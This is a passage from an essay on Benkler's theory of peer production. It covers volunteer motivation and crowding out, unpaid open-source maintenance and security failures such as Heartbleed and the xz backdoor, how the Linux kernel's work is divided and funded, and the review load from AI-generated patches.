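In other cases, a company makes the part that can't be divided and leaves the rest to others. Intel designs processors at great expense, and companies, individual users and open collaborations write software for them. Volunteers can contribute to that software without being able to design a chip, but they have to work with the processors Intel decides to make.

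## Why people contribute, and which work goes undone

Benkler's argument about matching talent to tasks assumed that people would want to contribute. Near the end of *Coase's Penguin*, he addressed an economist's doubt that anyone would keep working on something they can't own once the novelty has worn off. His first answer was that people are rewarded indirectly. They enjoy making things, learn skills that employers pay for, gain a reputation, or sell advice about a program they gave away. Services brought in nearly two-thirds of the American software industry's revenue in 1997, so there was plenty of money to earn around free programs. Benkler then wrote an equation to explain what a list of motives can't, which is why some projects attract many contributors while others attract none, and what happens when somebody offers to pay.

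### The reward equation

Benkler supposed that people weigh money, pleasure and social reward together. In slightly simplified notation:

R = M(s) + H + SP(p, jalt)

- R is the total reward that a person expects from an activity.
- M is money, and s, for satiation, is how quickly extra money loses its value to her.
- H is the pleasure of the activity itself.
- SP is the social and psychological reward, such as respect, friendship or the sense of having done something worthwhile.
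- p is the effect that her own pay has on SP, which can be positive or negative.
- jalt, short for jealousy or altruism, is the effect that other people's pay has on SP.

A person chooses the activity with the greater total reward (R), so she may turn down the better-paid of two activities. Whether pay adds to or reduces the social and psychological part of that reward (the sign of p) depends on her culture and her role. Benkler imagines three lawyers who each consider writing the same paper. A high fee adds to a practising attorney's standing, but for a judge it would be a bribe. An academic loses credibility if an interested party pays her, but gains some if the money comes from a peer-reviewed grant.

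When p is zero or positive, pay always makes an activity more attractive. When p is negative, a payment increases M but reduces SP, so the total can rise or fall.

Suppose a programmer has finished her day's work and could spend the evening fixing a bug in a free program. In invented units of satisfaction, the pleasure of the work is worth 6 to her and the thanks of other users 10. She has earned enough that day that an extra dollar is worth only 0.4 to her. Any payment would make the work feel like overtime and reduce the value of the thanks to 7.

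| | Money | Pleasure | Social reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| $5 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 15 |
| $50 | 20 | 6 | 7 | 33 |

If watching a film is worth 15.5 to her, she will fix the bug for nothing, but if someone offers her $5 to fix it, she will watch the film instead. Being paid makes the thanks worth less to her, and only an offer above $7.50 would make up for that. A student who is short of cash and values each dollar at 0.9 would welcome the $5, because it would raise his total from 16 to 17.5.

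The example assumes that the first dollar causes the entire loss of unpaid motivation, known as crowding out. Benkler gave no formula for this loss, and if it grew with the payment, even $50 might not be enough to offset it. But in *Sharing Nicely* (2004), he argued that a low payment adds so little money that crowding out is likely to outweigh it.

Paying for very small contributions may not be worthwhile. If a contribution is worth two cents and arranging payment costs ten, no one will buy it, but a website can still collect it from a volunteer if thanking them costs less than two cents. A job of 30,000 hours needs only one hour from each of 30,000 people, and Benkler concluded that a project with enough contributors hardly needs to pay any of them.

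The equation is better for organising examples than for predicting behaviour, because one can choose p afterwards to fit whatever people did. Its usefulness depends on evidence that p is sometimes negative enough to matter.

### Blood donors and late parents

The oldest evidence Benkler relies on comes from *The Gift Relationship* (1971), by the British social scientist Richard Titmuss. Titmuss compared Britain, where blood donors were volunteers, with the United States, where many people sold their blood. He put the hepatitis rate at under 1 percent in Britain and possibly as high as 3.6 percent in the United States. He also argued that a market in blood discouraged people from giving it.

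The economist Kenneth Arrow replied that Titmuss had offered no reason why letting some people sell blood should make others less willing to give it, and that only data could settle the question. Another economist, Robert Solow, noted that people who sell blood are more likely to have hepatitis and have a reason to hide it. That would explain the difference in quality between sold and donated blood even if payment had no effect on volunteers. A later historian complained that Titmuss had largely ignored the American Red Cross, which collected about 40 percent of the blood in the United States.

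In the 1970s the United States stopped nearly all commercial collection of whole blood, and in 2001 eight million volunteers gave 15 million units. Volunteers could evidently supply a large country with blood, but this doesn't show that payment had been keeping them away.

The economist Bruno Frey and others later looked for crowding out in many settings. The best-known study is Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), which looked at ten day-care centres in Haifa. Six of them began to fine parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Perhaps parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. The study applies only indirectly to volunteers, because the centres charged people for bad behaviour rather than paying them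 for good behaviour.

Frey's explanation was that outside rewards and penalties make people feel controlled or undervalued. Benkler doubted that this fully explained why an offer of money, which anyone can refuse, would have the same effect as a penalty. He suggested that the offer can be insulting, because offering someone money to do what a decent person ought to do implies that she isn't decent.

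Later experiments on blood donation support a narrower claim than Titmuss's, that a small payment can put people off but usually hasn't. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008), offered Swedish students about $7 to take the health examination for new donors. The share of women who agreed fell from 52 to 30 percent, while the payment had no clear effect on men. The fall among women disappeared when they could give the money to charity. But *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations* (2013), a review of field studies by Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim, found that 18 of 19 rewards, such as gift cards and T-shirts, had increased donations.

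### Testing motives on Wikipedia

Benkler helped run one of the first tests of these motives on people already contributing to a commons. In *Cooperation in a Peer Production Economy* (2013), Algan, Benkler and colleagues had 850 Wikipedia contributors play games for money and compared their choices in the games with their editing.

In one of the games, four players each start with $10. Every dollar a player puts into a common pot becomes $1.60, which all four share equally, so she gets back only 40 cents. A selfish player therefore puts in nothing, although all four would end up with $16 if they put in everything. Players also state how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three. A player who at least matches the others is a reciprocator, and one who gives everything whatever the others give is an altruist.

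Algan and colleagues found that people who reciprocated in the games, or who cared about their image among other editors, contributed more to Wikipedia. Altruism, which they measured in a different game where a player gives money away, did not predict contributions.

In *Public Good Superstars* (2024), Hergueux, Algan and colleagues, much the same team, followed 730 of the editors for nine years. Only about 7 percent had been free-riders in the game, while 38 percent were full reciprocators, 47 percent partly matched the others and about 9 percent were altruists. Full reciprocators later made 58 percent more edits than the free-riders and partial matchers. Altruists wrote about twice as much text as that same group, which seems hard to reconcile with the earlier result, though the sample contained few altruists.

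To measure concern for image, Hergueux and colleagues paid 510 people to judge how far each editor's profile page advertised the editor's skills. They classed editors who had received a barnstar, an award one editor can give another, as "superstars". Among superstars, only concern for image still predicted how much they wrote. But words written by image-conscious editors survived about 38 percent fewer later revisions. Anyone can look up how many edits a person has made, but judging the quality of those edits takes time, and editors who wrote better text did not receive more barnstars. Social rewards can therefore distort effort, as a badly designed bonus does.

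These correlations come from volunteers who clicked on a banner, and editors who care about their image may differ from the rest in other ways. *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017) gives stronger evidence of cause and effect because Gallus gave out awards at random. Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, she excluded vandals and advertisers from the newcomers to the German-language Wikipedia, then randomly chose 150 of the rest to receive an "Edelweiss with Star" on their discussion pages. The award had no cash value, and since most editors use pseudonyms, it was unlikely to help anyone's career.

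Among the 4,007 newcomers Gallus compared, 42 percent of the winners were active in the following month, against 35 percent of the others. The gap narrowed but lasted for four quarters. The award also raised the share who took part in discussion pages, where editors coordinate their work, from 13 to 19 percent. Some winners were only posting their thanks, but a five-point gap in overall activity remained when Gallus excluded the award's page and the editors' own pages. Recognition can apparently draw people into some of the duller work, at least when the task is small and the reward is new.

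In a separate experiment, Algan, Benkler and colleagues ran similar games with 1,200 open-source software developers and found that those with stronger social motives joined fewer projects but cooperated more intensively in them.

### What contributors say about their motives

In surveys, programmers also rank money low among their reasons for contributing. *Investigating Notable Metadata Practices in PyPI Libraries* (2026) includes 61 replies from maintainers of Python libraries explaining why they had not linked to a donation page. Some had principled reasons, such as the maintainer who wrote, "I code for fun, not for money."

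Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *The Shifting Sands of Motivation*, asked 242 open-source contributors in mid-2020 why they took part, reusing questions from three surveys of the early 2000s. These are the shares who agreed with each reason, averaged where several questions covered it:

| Reason for contributing | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Learning | 93% |
| Fun | 91% |
| Altruism | 85% |
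| Kinship with the community | 80% |
| Career | 67% |
| Pay | 28% |

Only 26 percent of respondents received any money for the work, so the low figure for pay as a motive partly reflects who answered the survey. Gerosa and colleagues found that social motives and reputation had become more common since the early surveys. People who began contributing for a practical reason often stayed because they enjoyed it, and long-time contributors tended to become more altruistic.

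Nearly half of the respondents came through a link on Twitter, so they may not be typical. Even a better sample would include only people who have found something they like doing, so it wouldn't show which tasks nobody picked up.

### The tasks nobody enjoys

In 2000 Robert Glass, a writer on software engineering, compared recruiting programmers for a free operating system to Tom Sawyer's trick of getting other boys to whitewash his fence, which works only while the job looks like fun. He expected such projects to die eventually because too many of the necessary tasks were dull. Benkler cited this argument in a footnote as a well-expressed example of the sceptics' view.

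Glass was wrong about Linux, because employers now pay for most of the work on the kernel. Benkler described the beginnings of this in 2002, by which time IBM had committed a billion dollars to supporting Linux and Apache. A company that sells servers has a good reason to maintain the software that runs on them. It has less reason to maintain a small library that thousands of programs use if it can assume that somebody else is doing so.

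Maintaining a software library means reading bug reports, reviewing other people's changes and keeping old features working. This work is hard to divide among 30,000 strangers with an hour each, because reviewers have to know the code well and stay involved from week to week. Three security failures show what can happen when very few people do it.

**OpenSSL and Heartbleed (2014).** OpenSSL is a library that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites, and a large part of the web relied on it. Steve Marquess, who managed the project's money, wrote in *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride* (2014) that the project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer, Stephen Henson. Most of its income came from contract work for particular clients, who had little reason to pay for general upkeep.

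A doctoral student had contributed a feature called heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length. An attacker could send one letter, claim that it was 64,000 letters long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords or encryption keys. Henson had reviewed the code and missed the mistake, which went out to users in March 2012 and went unreported for two years. Very few qualified people were looking at OpenSSL, so it did not meet the condition in Eric Raymond's often-repeated saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

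**Log4j (2021).** Programs written in Java use Log4j to record events such as failed logins. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation maintained it, mostly outside their day jobs. In 2013 they accepted a feature that let log entries trigger lookups elsewhere on a network. In 2021 security researchers realised how dangerous this was. If an attacker got a certain line of text into the log, for example by typing it into a chat window, the server would fetch and run the attacker's code.

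While the team worked through the nights on a repair, maintainer Volkan Yazıcı complained publicly that people were abusing them over unpaid work. He said the whole team disliked the feature but had kept it so that older programs would still work. Removing an old feature is thankless, since the people who still use it complain and nobody else notices. More money might not have led the team to remove the feature, but it would have paid for someone to examine what it could do.

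**The xz backdoor (2024).** Nearly every version of Linux includes xz Utils, a set of tools for compressing files. Lasse Collin had maintained it almost alone for well over a decade. In June 2022, people on the mailing list complained about slow progress. He replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was an unpaid hobby project.

Someone using the name Jia Tan had been sending in useful changes since late 2021. Tan gradually took over more of the work and eventually gained the right to publish new versions. Several of the complaints probably came from false identities created to push Collin into accepting help. In February 2024, Tan published a version with hidden code that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the code the next month after noticing that remote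 logins were taking half a second too long. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux. Glass had predicted that no one would volunteer for dull work, but Tan did it at xz for two years in order to sabotage the software.

Companies with paid staff also release software with serious flaws, such as the one in Microsoft Windows that allowed the WannaCry attack to spread in 2017. But a company can assign more people to a neglected component once it sees the danger, whereas Collin had no colleagues to call on.

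### How few people the value depends on

Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou tried to measure what companies gain from this work in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024). They identified the open-source packages companies used from scans of the code in their products and websites. They used the number of lines in each package to estimate how many hours it would take to write again, and priced those hours at programmers' wages.

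Rewriting every package once would cost about $4.15 billion. If each firm had to write its own copy of every package it used, the total would be $8.8 trillion, about 2,100 times as much. The larger figure doesn't measure what open source adds to the economy, because firms would instead buy a program from a supplier, share the cost or do without. The smaller figure covers the code as it stands but not the years of upkeep.

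Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou also found that about 5 percent of the developers had produced 96 percent of the larger value. So a small group writes the code that companies use most, though many others may contribute. If members of that group leave, others don't always replace them. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) cites a study of 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, which found that 16 percent had been abandoned. New developers revived 128 of those projects, but the other 187 did not recover.

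Benkler was not worried about people who use a program and contribute nothing, because they don't use it up, and a larger audience can even help contributors who want a reputation or customers. He is right about the program, but users also send questions, bug reports and feature requests. A maintainer's time is rival, since an hour spent on one of these is unavailable for the rest. *BurnRiSc* (2026) describes this demand as arriving "without limit from users who bear no cost in generating it". No manager can pass the work to someone else, and AI-generated bug reports now add to it.

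### Maintainers' pay and burnout

Most maintainers are not paid for this work. In mid-2024 the company Tidelift surveyed more than 400 of them and found that 60 percent were unpaid (*60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*). Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* reports that 22 percent of maintainers had given up a project and another 36 percent had considered it. The share who said the pay was too low to make the work worthwhile rose from 32 percent in the previous survey to 38 percent. Tidelift had an interest in the subject because its business was paying maintainers on behalf of corporate customers, and maintainers with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

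A report on burnout in open source by the researcher Miranda Heath identifies six connected causes, including the difficulty of getting paid, according to It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away*. Developers who burn out start to avoid the work, lose their temper with users and become cynical about the project, and many then leave. In a passage reprinted in *Open source maintainers need to go in with open eyes*, Heath argues that people who work for love and give the results away are "vulnerable to exploitation and harm".

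Pay is unlikely to eliminate burnout. It's FOSS mentions a 2023 survey in which 73 percent of 26,348 developers had experienced burnout at some point, and most professional developers have salaries. Nobody has yet shown on a large scale that maintainers burn out less once a project has steady funding. As *BurnRiSc* explains, researchers have had to recruit people to answer questionnaires, which keeps the samples small.

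### What funders pay for

Within weeks of Heartbleed's disclosure, a group of technology companies set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative through the Linux Foundation. The initiative paid for two full-time developers at OpenSSL. Later funders have tried to act before a disaster.

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which began as the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022, spends public money on software that many other programs depend on. It commissions specific maintenance, such as clearing old bugs, improving tests and documentation, or preparing a safer release. It also pays for security audits, rewards people who find flaws, and runs a fellowship for individual maintainers. By the end of 2024 it had put more than €20 million into about 60 technologies, including Log4j.

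Alpha-Omega, another Linux Foundation project, started in 2022 with $5 million from Microsoft and Google and pays only for security work. It has funded security staff at organisations such as the Python Software Foundation and the Rust Foundation, which support two widely used programming languages. A full-time employee at one of these foundations can monitor the security of thousands of packages whose maintainers have no time to do so.

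GitHub's *$100 million for open source* announced that individuals and companies had given more than $100 million through GitHub Sponsors, which lets anyone donate to a developer. Donors choose the recipients, so the money tends to go to developers they have heard of. Ralph Goers, one of Log4j's main authors, had three sponsors before the flaw in the software became public.

Maintenance is awkward to fund because, when it succeeds, nothing appears to happen. *Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2026), a report on a workshop of academics and people from industry, lists as an open question how to finance long-term upkeep whose benefits are too spread out to measure easily. When a contract pays for a specific improvement, it is easy to check that the work was done, but the contract ends when the improvement is finished.

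### Whether pay has driven volunteers away

The reward equation suggests that this money could weaken the motives of the maintainer who receives it, through p, or those of the colleagues who don't, through jalt.

Volunteers who moderated AOL's discussion boards left when they realised that they were making the company more valuable, and Benkler thought the reason might be that other people were being paid. Free software did not seem to lose volunteers this way. They stayed even though some people had made fortunes from Linux while leaders of major projects earned only honour. Benkler wondered whether they would have stayed if Linus Torvalds himself had sold the system.

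Debian is a version of Linux put together by volunteers. In 2006, a group of its developers raised money to pay two release managers to work full-time for about a month each, so that the next version would be ready in December. Other developers objected to paying some members and not others, and several said they had lost the motivation to do their own unpaid work. The version came out in April 2007, four months late. Debian releases had often been late, so the payments may not have caused the delay.

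The evidence is better on the people who receive the money. *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (Conti, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) followed about 100,000 GitHub users and compared how the output of different groups changed after GitHub Sponsors began. Developers who signed up produced more, even though signing up did not itself bring them any money. Those who then received a sponsorship did not write less code, but they started fewer new projects and did less for the community, and these declines were long-lasting. The net effect on output appears to be positive.

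Conti and colleagues suggest that the reward may have crowded out intrinsic motivation. The amount of money made no difference in their data, which fits the idea that any payment at all changes how an activity feels. A less worrying explanation for part of the result is that developers with sponsors may feel obliged to keep working on the program their sponsors already use, and so put off starting another.

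Medappa and Tunc, in *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software*, found a pattern closer to this second explanation. They distinguished creating software from maintaining it and concluded that sponsorship increased maintenance but had little effect on most creative work. Creative work did fall among the contributors most involved in the community. Sponsored developers also asked and answered fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, but kept editing and reviewing there as before.

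On this evidence, paying maintainers shifts some of their effort from new projects and helping others to the work that Glass expected volunteers to neglect. This is probably a good trade for a library like OpenSSL, which needs reviewers far more than new features. Neither study measured how sponsorship affected the recipients' unpaid colleagues, so Benkler's question about jealousy is still open. Some maintainers also don't want the money. A donation will not help someone who codes for fun and has no free time left, but a funder could pay another person to review the changes.

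## How Linux divides and combines its work, and who is paid for it

Lasse Collin maintained xz almost alone for more than a decade, but no single person could do that for Linux. The kernel had nearly 22 million lines of code by its 25th anniversary, according to *Linux at 25* (Ramel, 2016), and it has kept growing. Benkler argued in *Coase's Penguin* that peer production can handle a project of any cost or complexity if the work divides into parts, most of the parts are small, and combining them takes little effort.

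### Modularity, granularity and integration

Modularity is how far a project can be split into parts that people can make independently. Someone writing a webcam driver, the code that lets the kernel operate the webcam, doesn't need to know what others are doing to the file system or wait for them to finish. Modularity mattered to Benkler because his matching argument depends on people being free to choose what they work on and when.

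Granularity is the size of a project's parts, measured by the time and effort each takes one contributor. More people can take part when the smallest useful contribution is small, because many will give ten minutes to a project they like but very few will give a month. Benkler concluded that most parts of a large project have to be small, but that a mix of sizes works better than a single size because a company like IBM can take on more than a hobbyist can. Parts can also be too small. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to check a corrected comma, the correction is not worth making.

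Integration means checking contributions, keeping out careless or malicious work, and combining the rest into a working whole. Benkler regarded it as a central limit on what peers can produce. Anyone who spends heavily on integration will want to own the result to recover the cost, and contributors who thought they were adding to a commons will then lose interest. He described several ways to keep that spending down. Software can do some of the work, as it did for NASA's crater maps. Participants can check each other, as on Slashdot, where readers rated comments and most registered users could also review the ratings. Shared norms, such as Wikipedia's commitment to objectivity, also help. A project can also bring back a little hierarchy or paid work for integration alone, as Linux does.

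Benkler expected that novels, at least in their current form, would be hard to produce through peer production. A volunteer could write a scene in an evening, but the scenes have to fit together, and he observed that most collaborative fiction sites produced something too disjointed for readers who wanted a novel. The most successful attempt he knew of was a website called The Company Therapist, where contributors wrote interview notes or comments for the files of an imaginary therapist. Readers expect a file to contain fragments by different people, so changes of voice did no harm.

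Much of the kernel consists of parts that people can work on separately. A driver serves one kind of device, and a mistake in its design rarely forces anyone to rewrite another driver. Changes to shared code are harder to isolate. *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (Corbet, 2026) reports that, for the April 2026 release, Kees Cook introduced a new way for kernel code to request memory, which meant changing thousands of places that used the old one. Nobody could have split that job into ten-minute tasks for people who had never seen the kernel.

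### The path of a patch

A proposed change to the kernel is called a patch. Suppose that a programmer's laptop loses its sound whenever it wakes from sleep, and she finds the faulty line in the driver. Her fix would normally take this route:

1. She looks up who maintains the sound code in a file that comes with the kernel, and prepares the patch against that maintainer's copy of the source, known as a tree.
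2. She describes the problem and adds a "Signed-off-by" line with her name. According to *Sign your work*, a text the kernel developers publish, the line certifies that she wrote the patch or otherwise has the right to pass it on as open source.
3. She emails the patch as plain text to a public mailing list. Other developers reply with objections, and she sends a new version.
4. Once the main objections are settled, the maintainer of that part of the kernel, or subsystem, adds a sign-off and takes the patch into the subsystem's tree.
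5. Developers test it together with changes waiting in other subsystems, which can reveal conflicts that nobody noticed on the list.
6. Linus Torvalds takes the subsystem's collected changes into the main version of the kernel, called the mainline.

Each release cycle takes nine or ten weeks. Torvalds accepts most new work during a "merge window" of about two weeks at the start, and the rest of the cycle is mainly for fixes.

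Developers collect and test patches before the merge window opens, so the mainline can then take them in at a rate approaching 1,000 a day, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*. In the two-week window that closed on 28 June 2026, 13,412 changes reached the mainline, according to LWN's *The rest of the 7.2 merge window*. BayLibre (2026), a contractor that works on the kernel, counted 16,418 in the finished release.

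Torvalds can't read every patch, so he relies on subsystem maintainers, who may in turn rely on others responsible for smaller areas. Ramel reported that Torvalds had personally signed off only 169 patches, or 0.2 percent of the total, in the period covered by the Linux Foundation's 2016 study, because he had been delegating more of the work for years.

A patch can get stuck at any of these steps. Maintainers have their own ways of working, and according to an older version of the Linux kernel documentation, most of them have day jobs, so a newcomer's patch may not be their top priority. If nobody objects to the patch but nobody merges it, the author should keep updating and resending it. Someone who has tried everything else can appeal to Andrew Morton, a senior maintainer. According to the Linux kernel documentation, he can often "unjam" a blocked patch, though he may disagree with its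 author.

Review doesn't catch every mistake. In *Some 6.16 development statistics*, Corbet (2025) counted 16 changes in Linux 6.16 that fixed mistakes from before 2005, when the kernel's current change records begin.

### Where the work narrows

Jonathan Corbet edits LWN, a news site that covers Linux, and publishes figures on who contributed to each release. He counts changesets, which are patches merged into the mainline kernel. A changeset may correct one line or add an entire driver. *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) reports 14,344 changesets from 2,141 developers in the February 2026 release.

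The contributions to 6.19 varied widely in size, as Benkler thought they should. Kuninori Morimoto, who has worked on the kernel since 2008, made 459 changes, most of them to reorganise the sound code. Cyril Chao, a first-time contributor, changed nearly 20,000 lines, most of them for a MediaTek chip driver. Many people contribute much less. Shortly before an earlier release came out, 419 of its 1,174 developers had contributed only one patch (Corbet, 2008).

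Far fewer people combine the work than write it. The 20 most active authors wrote about 18 percent of the changesets in Linux 6.19. The 20 busiest maintainers supplied about 47 percent of the sign-offs on other people's patches, and two of them, Jakub Kicinski and Mark Brown, supplied nearly 15 percent. Kicinski signed off on 991 patches in a 70-day cycle, about 14 a day.

Other developers do some of the checking. In 6.19, 56 percent of the patches had at least one named reviewer, and Charles Keepax alone reviewed 310. Kicinski, who helps maintain the networking code, tries to encourage reviewing. His *netdev development stats for 7.1* (Kicinski, 2026) gives contributors a score that rises when they review other people's patches and falls when they post their own. The score makes reviewing visible, as an edit count does for writing on Wikipedia, and it presumably has the same weakness, since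 a careful review and a hasty one may count the same.

Companies pay for most of this narrow part of the process. People known to be unpaid gave only 1.6 percent of the sign-offs on others' patches in 6.19. The shares by employer look different depending on whether one counts the patches that a company's staff wrote or those they approved:

| Employer | Share of changesets written | Share of sign-offs on others' patches |
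|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2.6% | 11.8% |
| Google | 7.7% | 9.9% |
| Intel | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Arm | 1.4% | 8.9% |
| AMD | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| Red Hat | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Meta and Google run huge numbers of servers on Linux, and they employ maintainers who handle many patches from outside the two companies. Intel writes more patches than anyone else, largely to support its own hardware.

In 2002 Benkler wrote that integration could take little enough effort for volunteers to sustain it on "low returns", and he gave the people who merged code into Linux as his example. That no longer describes the kernel. What happened is much closer to another possibility he allowed for, that firms could do the integration if they didn't need to capture the full value of the product.

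### The falling share of unpaid work

The Linux Foundation (2016), a nonprofit that technology companies support through membership fees, reported that the unpaid share of contributions to the kernel had fallen to 7.7 percent. Earlier reports in the series had put it at 14.6 percent in 2012, 13.6 percent in 2013 and 11.8 percent in 2014. Corbet wrote the 2016 report with Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer. They thought the most likely reason for the decline was that kernel developers were scarce, so volunteers who showed any ability soon got job offers. More than half of new developers were already being paid when they sent their first patch.

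Corbet's recent figures for single releases look like a continuation of this decline:

| Release | Developers | First-time contributors | Known employers | Changesets from people known to be unpaid | Changesets of unknown affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.16 (July 2025) | 2,057 | 310 | 209 | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| 6.19 (February 2026) | 2,141 | 333 | 227 | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| 7.0 (April 2026) | 2,362 | 489 | 225 | 4.2% | 11.7% |

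The two sets of numbers are not strictly comparable, because the 2016 figure covers many releases and more than 100,000 changesets, while each of Corbet's covers about ten weeks. The unpaid share fell from 6.5 to 3.9 percent in under seven months, and one or two people having a busy summer could account for part of that drop.

The unknown group matters more, because it makes it impossible to tell from these figures whether unpaid work has declined since 2016. It includes some volunteers and some people whose employers Corbet has not identified. The group grew from roughly 7 percent of changesets in the 2016 report to nearly 12 percent in 7.0, which Corbet links to the recent rise in first-time contributors, who are harder to trace. If all of them were volunteers, the unpaid share rose from about 14.5 to 15.9 percent over that period, and if none were, it fell from 7.7 to 4.2 percent.

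These categories are also rough. Benkler's IBM engineer would probably appear under IBM even for the code she wrote at home.

Comparing single releases at least avoids the problem of different periods. In 3.7, released at the end of 2012, unpaid developers made 1,435 changes and ranked first in LWN's table. In 6.19 they made 554 and ranked below five companies. They have clearly lost their lead, though the size of the fall depends on who is in the unknown group.

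The Linux kernel has plenty of contributors. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* that version 7.3, released on 18 October 2026, set records with 18,765 changesets from 3,021 developers, 807 of them new. Some of the release's bulk comes from definitions for AMD graphics hardware, and some from fixes and cleanup that people did with AI.

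### How long newcomers stay

Corbet also followed 5,424 developers who made their first contribution between early 2019 and mid-2022. Of these, 1,943, or 36 percent, contributed to only one release, and another 16 percent contributed to two. About a third contributed to at least four. Just under a fifth were still contributing in 2025, including two who had not missed a release.

Corbet left open whether these results are good or bad. The short stays are encouraging for Benkler's theory because they suggest that a person can make one useful change, such as the repair to the laptop's sound, and leave. A project that required everyone to commit for a year would have lost those 1,943 contributions. But a maintainer may have spent hours explaining the process to someone who never came back, and future maintainers have to come from the minority who stay. About a thousand people are still active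 after three to six years, which is a large pool by the standards of OpenSSL or xz.

The results may not hold for the newest contributors. Corbet suspects that quite a few of them use AI tools to find bugs and write patches they could not have managed alone, and nobody yet knows how many will keep contributing.

### A consortium or a commons

At least 86 percent of the changesets in Linux 6.19 came from people with a known employer or from consultants. On one reading, Linux has therefore become a consortium in which companies that compete elsewhere share the cost of software they all need. Benjamin Birkinbine criticises such arrangements in *Incorporating the Digital Commons* (2020), arguing that businesses have absorbed both free software and the way its developers work into ordinary profit-making. He also argues that writers on the commons should give more attention to labour and to the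 unequal power between communities and their corporate sponsors.

The kernel gives this reading a good deal of support. Companies choose which engineers to pay and usually have some say in what those engineers do, so the code tends to follow their needs. Even Torvalds draws his salary from the Linux Foundation, which depends on corporate members. If a manager assigns the work, the company has matched the person to the task as firms ordinarily do, so Linux's success is weaker evidence for the benefits of letting people choose their own tasks than Benkler hoped.

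Statistics on kernel development record who employs each developer but not who chose the task. A company may hire a maintainer so that she can continue the work she was already doing. Nobody has published a count of how many paid kernel developers choose their own work, so the share of paid work is a poor measure of how far managers direct the kernel.

Linux can also be seen as a commons regardless of who pays for the work, because no company owns it or directs all of it. No employer's staff wrote or approved more than 12 percent of the patches in version 6.19. An Intel manager can tell an Intel engineer to write a patch but can't tell a maintainer at Google to accept it. The licence also protects the commons, because a company that wanted to sell a closed version would need permission from every copyright holder or would have to replace their code. Thousands of people and companies hold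 copyright in the kernel, since a contributor's sign-off certifies the right to submit code but doesn't transfer the copyright.

Benkler had expected companies to accept terms like these. In 2002 he advised firms joining peer projects to make a credible commitment not to take over the result, since the threat of a takeover would drive contributors away. They would have to make their money from something else, as IBM did from servers. By paying engineers to work on Linux, IBM also avoided depending on another company's operating system. In *Peer Production, the Commons, and the Future of the Firm* (2017), Benkler still argued that the lasting success of peer production called into question how central firms are to innovation.

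A dispute in 2025 shows that doing the most work doesn't give a contributor control either. Kent Overstreet made more changes than anyone else to three releases in a row, ending with 6.16, mainly to stabilise the bcachefs file system. He had clashed repeatedly with other maintainers, in one case because he sent in a new feature after the merge window had closed. Torvalds removed bcachefs from the kernel later that year, using an authority that other developers accept and that no company gave him. Overstreet kept distributing it separately, but users then had to add it to their systems themselves.

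Linux is more clearly a commons in its ownership than it is peer production in how the work is done. Companies do work with one another largely as peers, coordinating on public mailing lists without paying or commanding one another. Within each company, though, managers and salaries do much of what Benkler thought self-selection would do. The kernel is therefore good evidence that rivals can build and maintain a very large shared program, but weaker evidence that volunteers could do so alone.

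Which parts of Linux get work also depends on who needs them. Hardware makers pay for drivers because their chips sell badly without them, and cloud companies pay for the networking code that their servers use. According to the Linux kernel documentation, an old release receives repairs for longer than usual only if a maintainer needs it and has time to do the work. Developers eventually remove code that no longer has users. In version 7.0, Ethan Nelson-Moore deleted the driver for a long-obsolete type of network card, and in 6.16 Kuniyuki Iwashima removed an entire network protocol.

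## What AI-written code does to volunteer projects

The Linux kernel can grow only as fast as a small group of maintainers can judge other people's work. A newcomer with a coding agent, an AI program that writes and tests code from a description, can now produce in minutes a patch that once took an evening. The time needed to write a patch used to limit how many arrived, and spending it was some evidence that the author understood the problem.

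### Cheap patches and scarce reviewers

An example with invented numbers shows how a project can get less done when it receives more contributions. A maintainer has four hours a week for review and needs 20 minutes to read each patch. Before AI, she receives 12 patches a week, half of them good, and merges six. With AI, she receives 40, of which eight are good, but she can't tell which until she has read them. She still has time to read only 12, and on average two or three of those are worth merging.

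| | Patches sent | Good patches | Patches she reads | Patches she merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 12 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| AI helps write | 40 | 8 | 12 | 2.4 |
| AI also discards three-quarters of the bad ones | 40 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| AI also halves her reading time | 40 | 8 | 16 | 8 |

With the AI filter, the maintainer's workload returns to its original level. If AI also halves her reading time, she merges all eight good patches in under three hours. This assumes that the filter never discards a good patch and that she trusts it enough not to check. Integration therefore becomes the bottleneck Benkler worried about if only humans review patches, but it may take less effort than it used to if AI reviews them too.

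### curl's security reports

curl is a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, and billions of devices contain it. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported real security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a Thousand Slops* (2025) that about a fifth of that year's reports were "AI slop", confident descriptions of flaws that did not exist. Each report took three or four members of a seven-person security team anywhere from half an hour to three hours.

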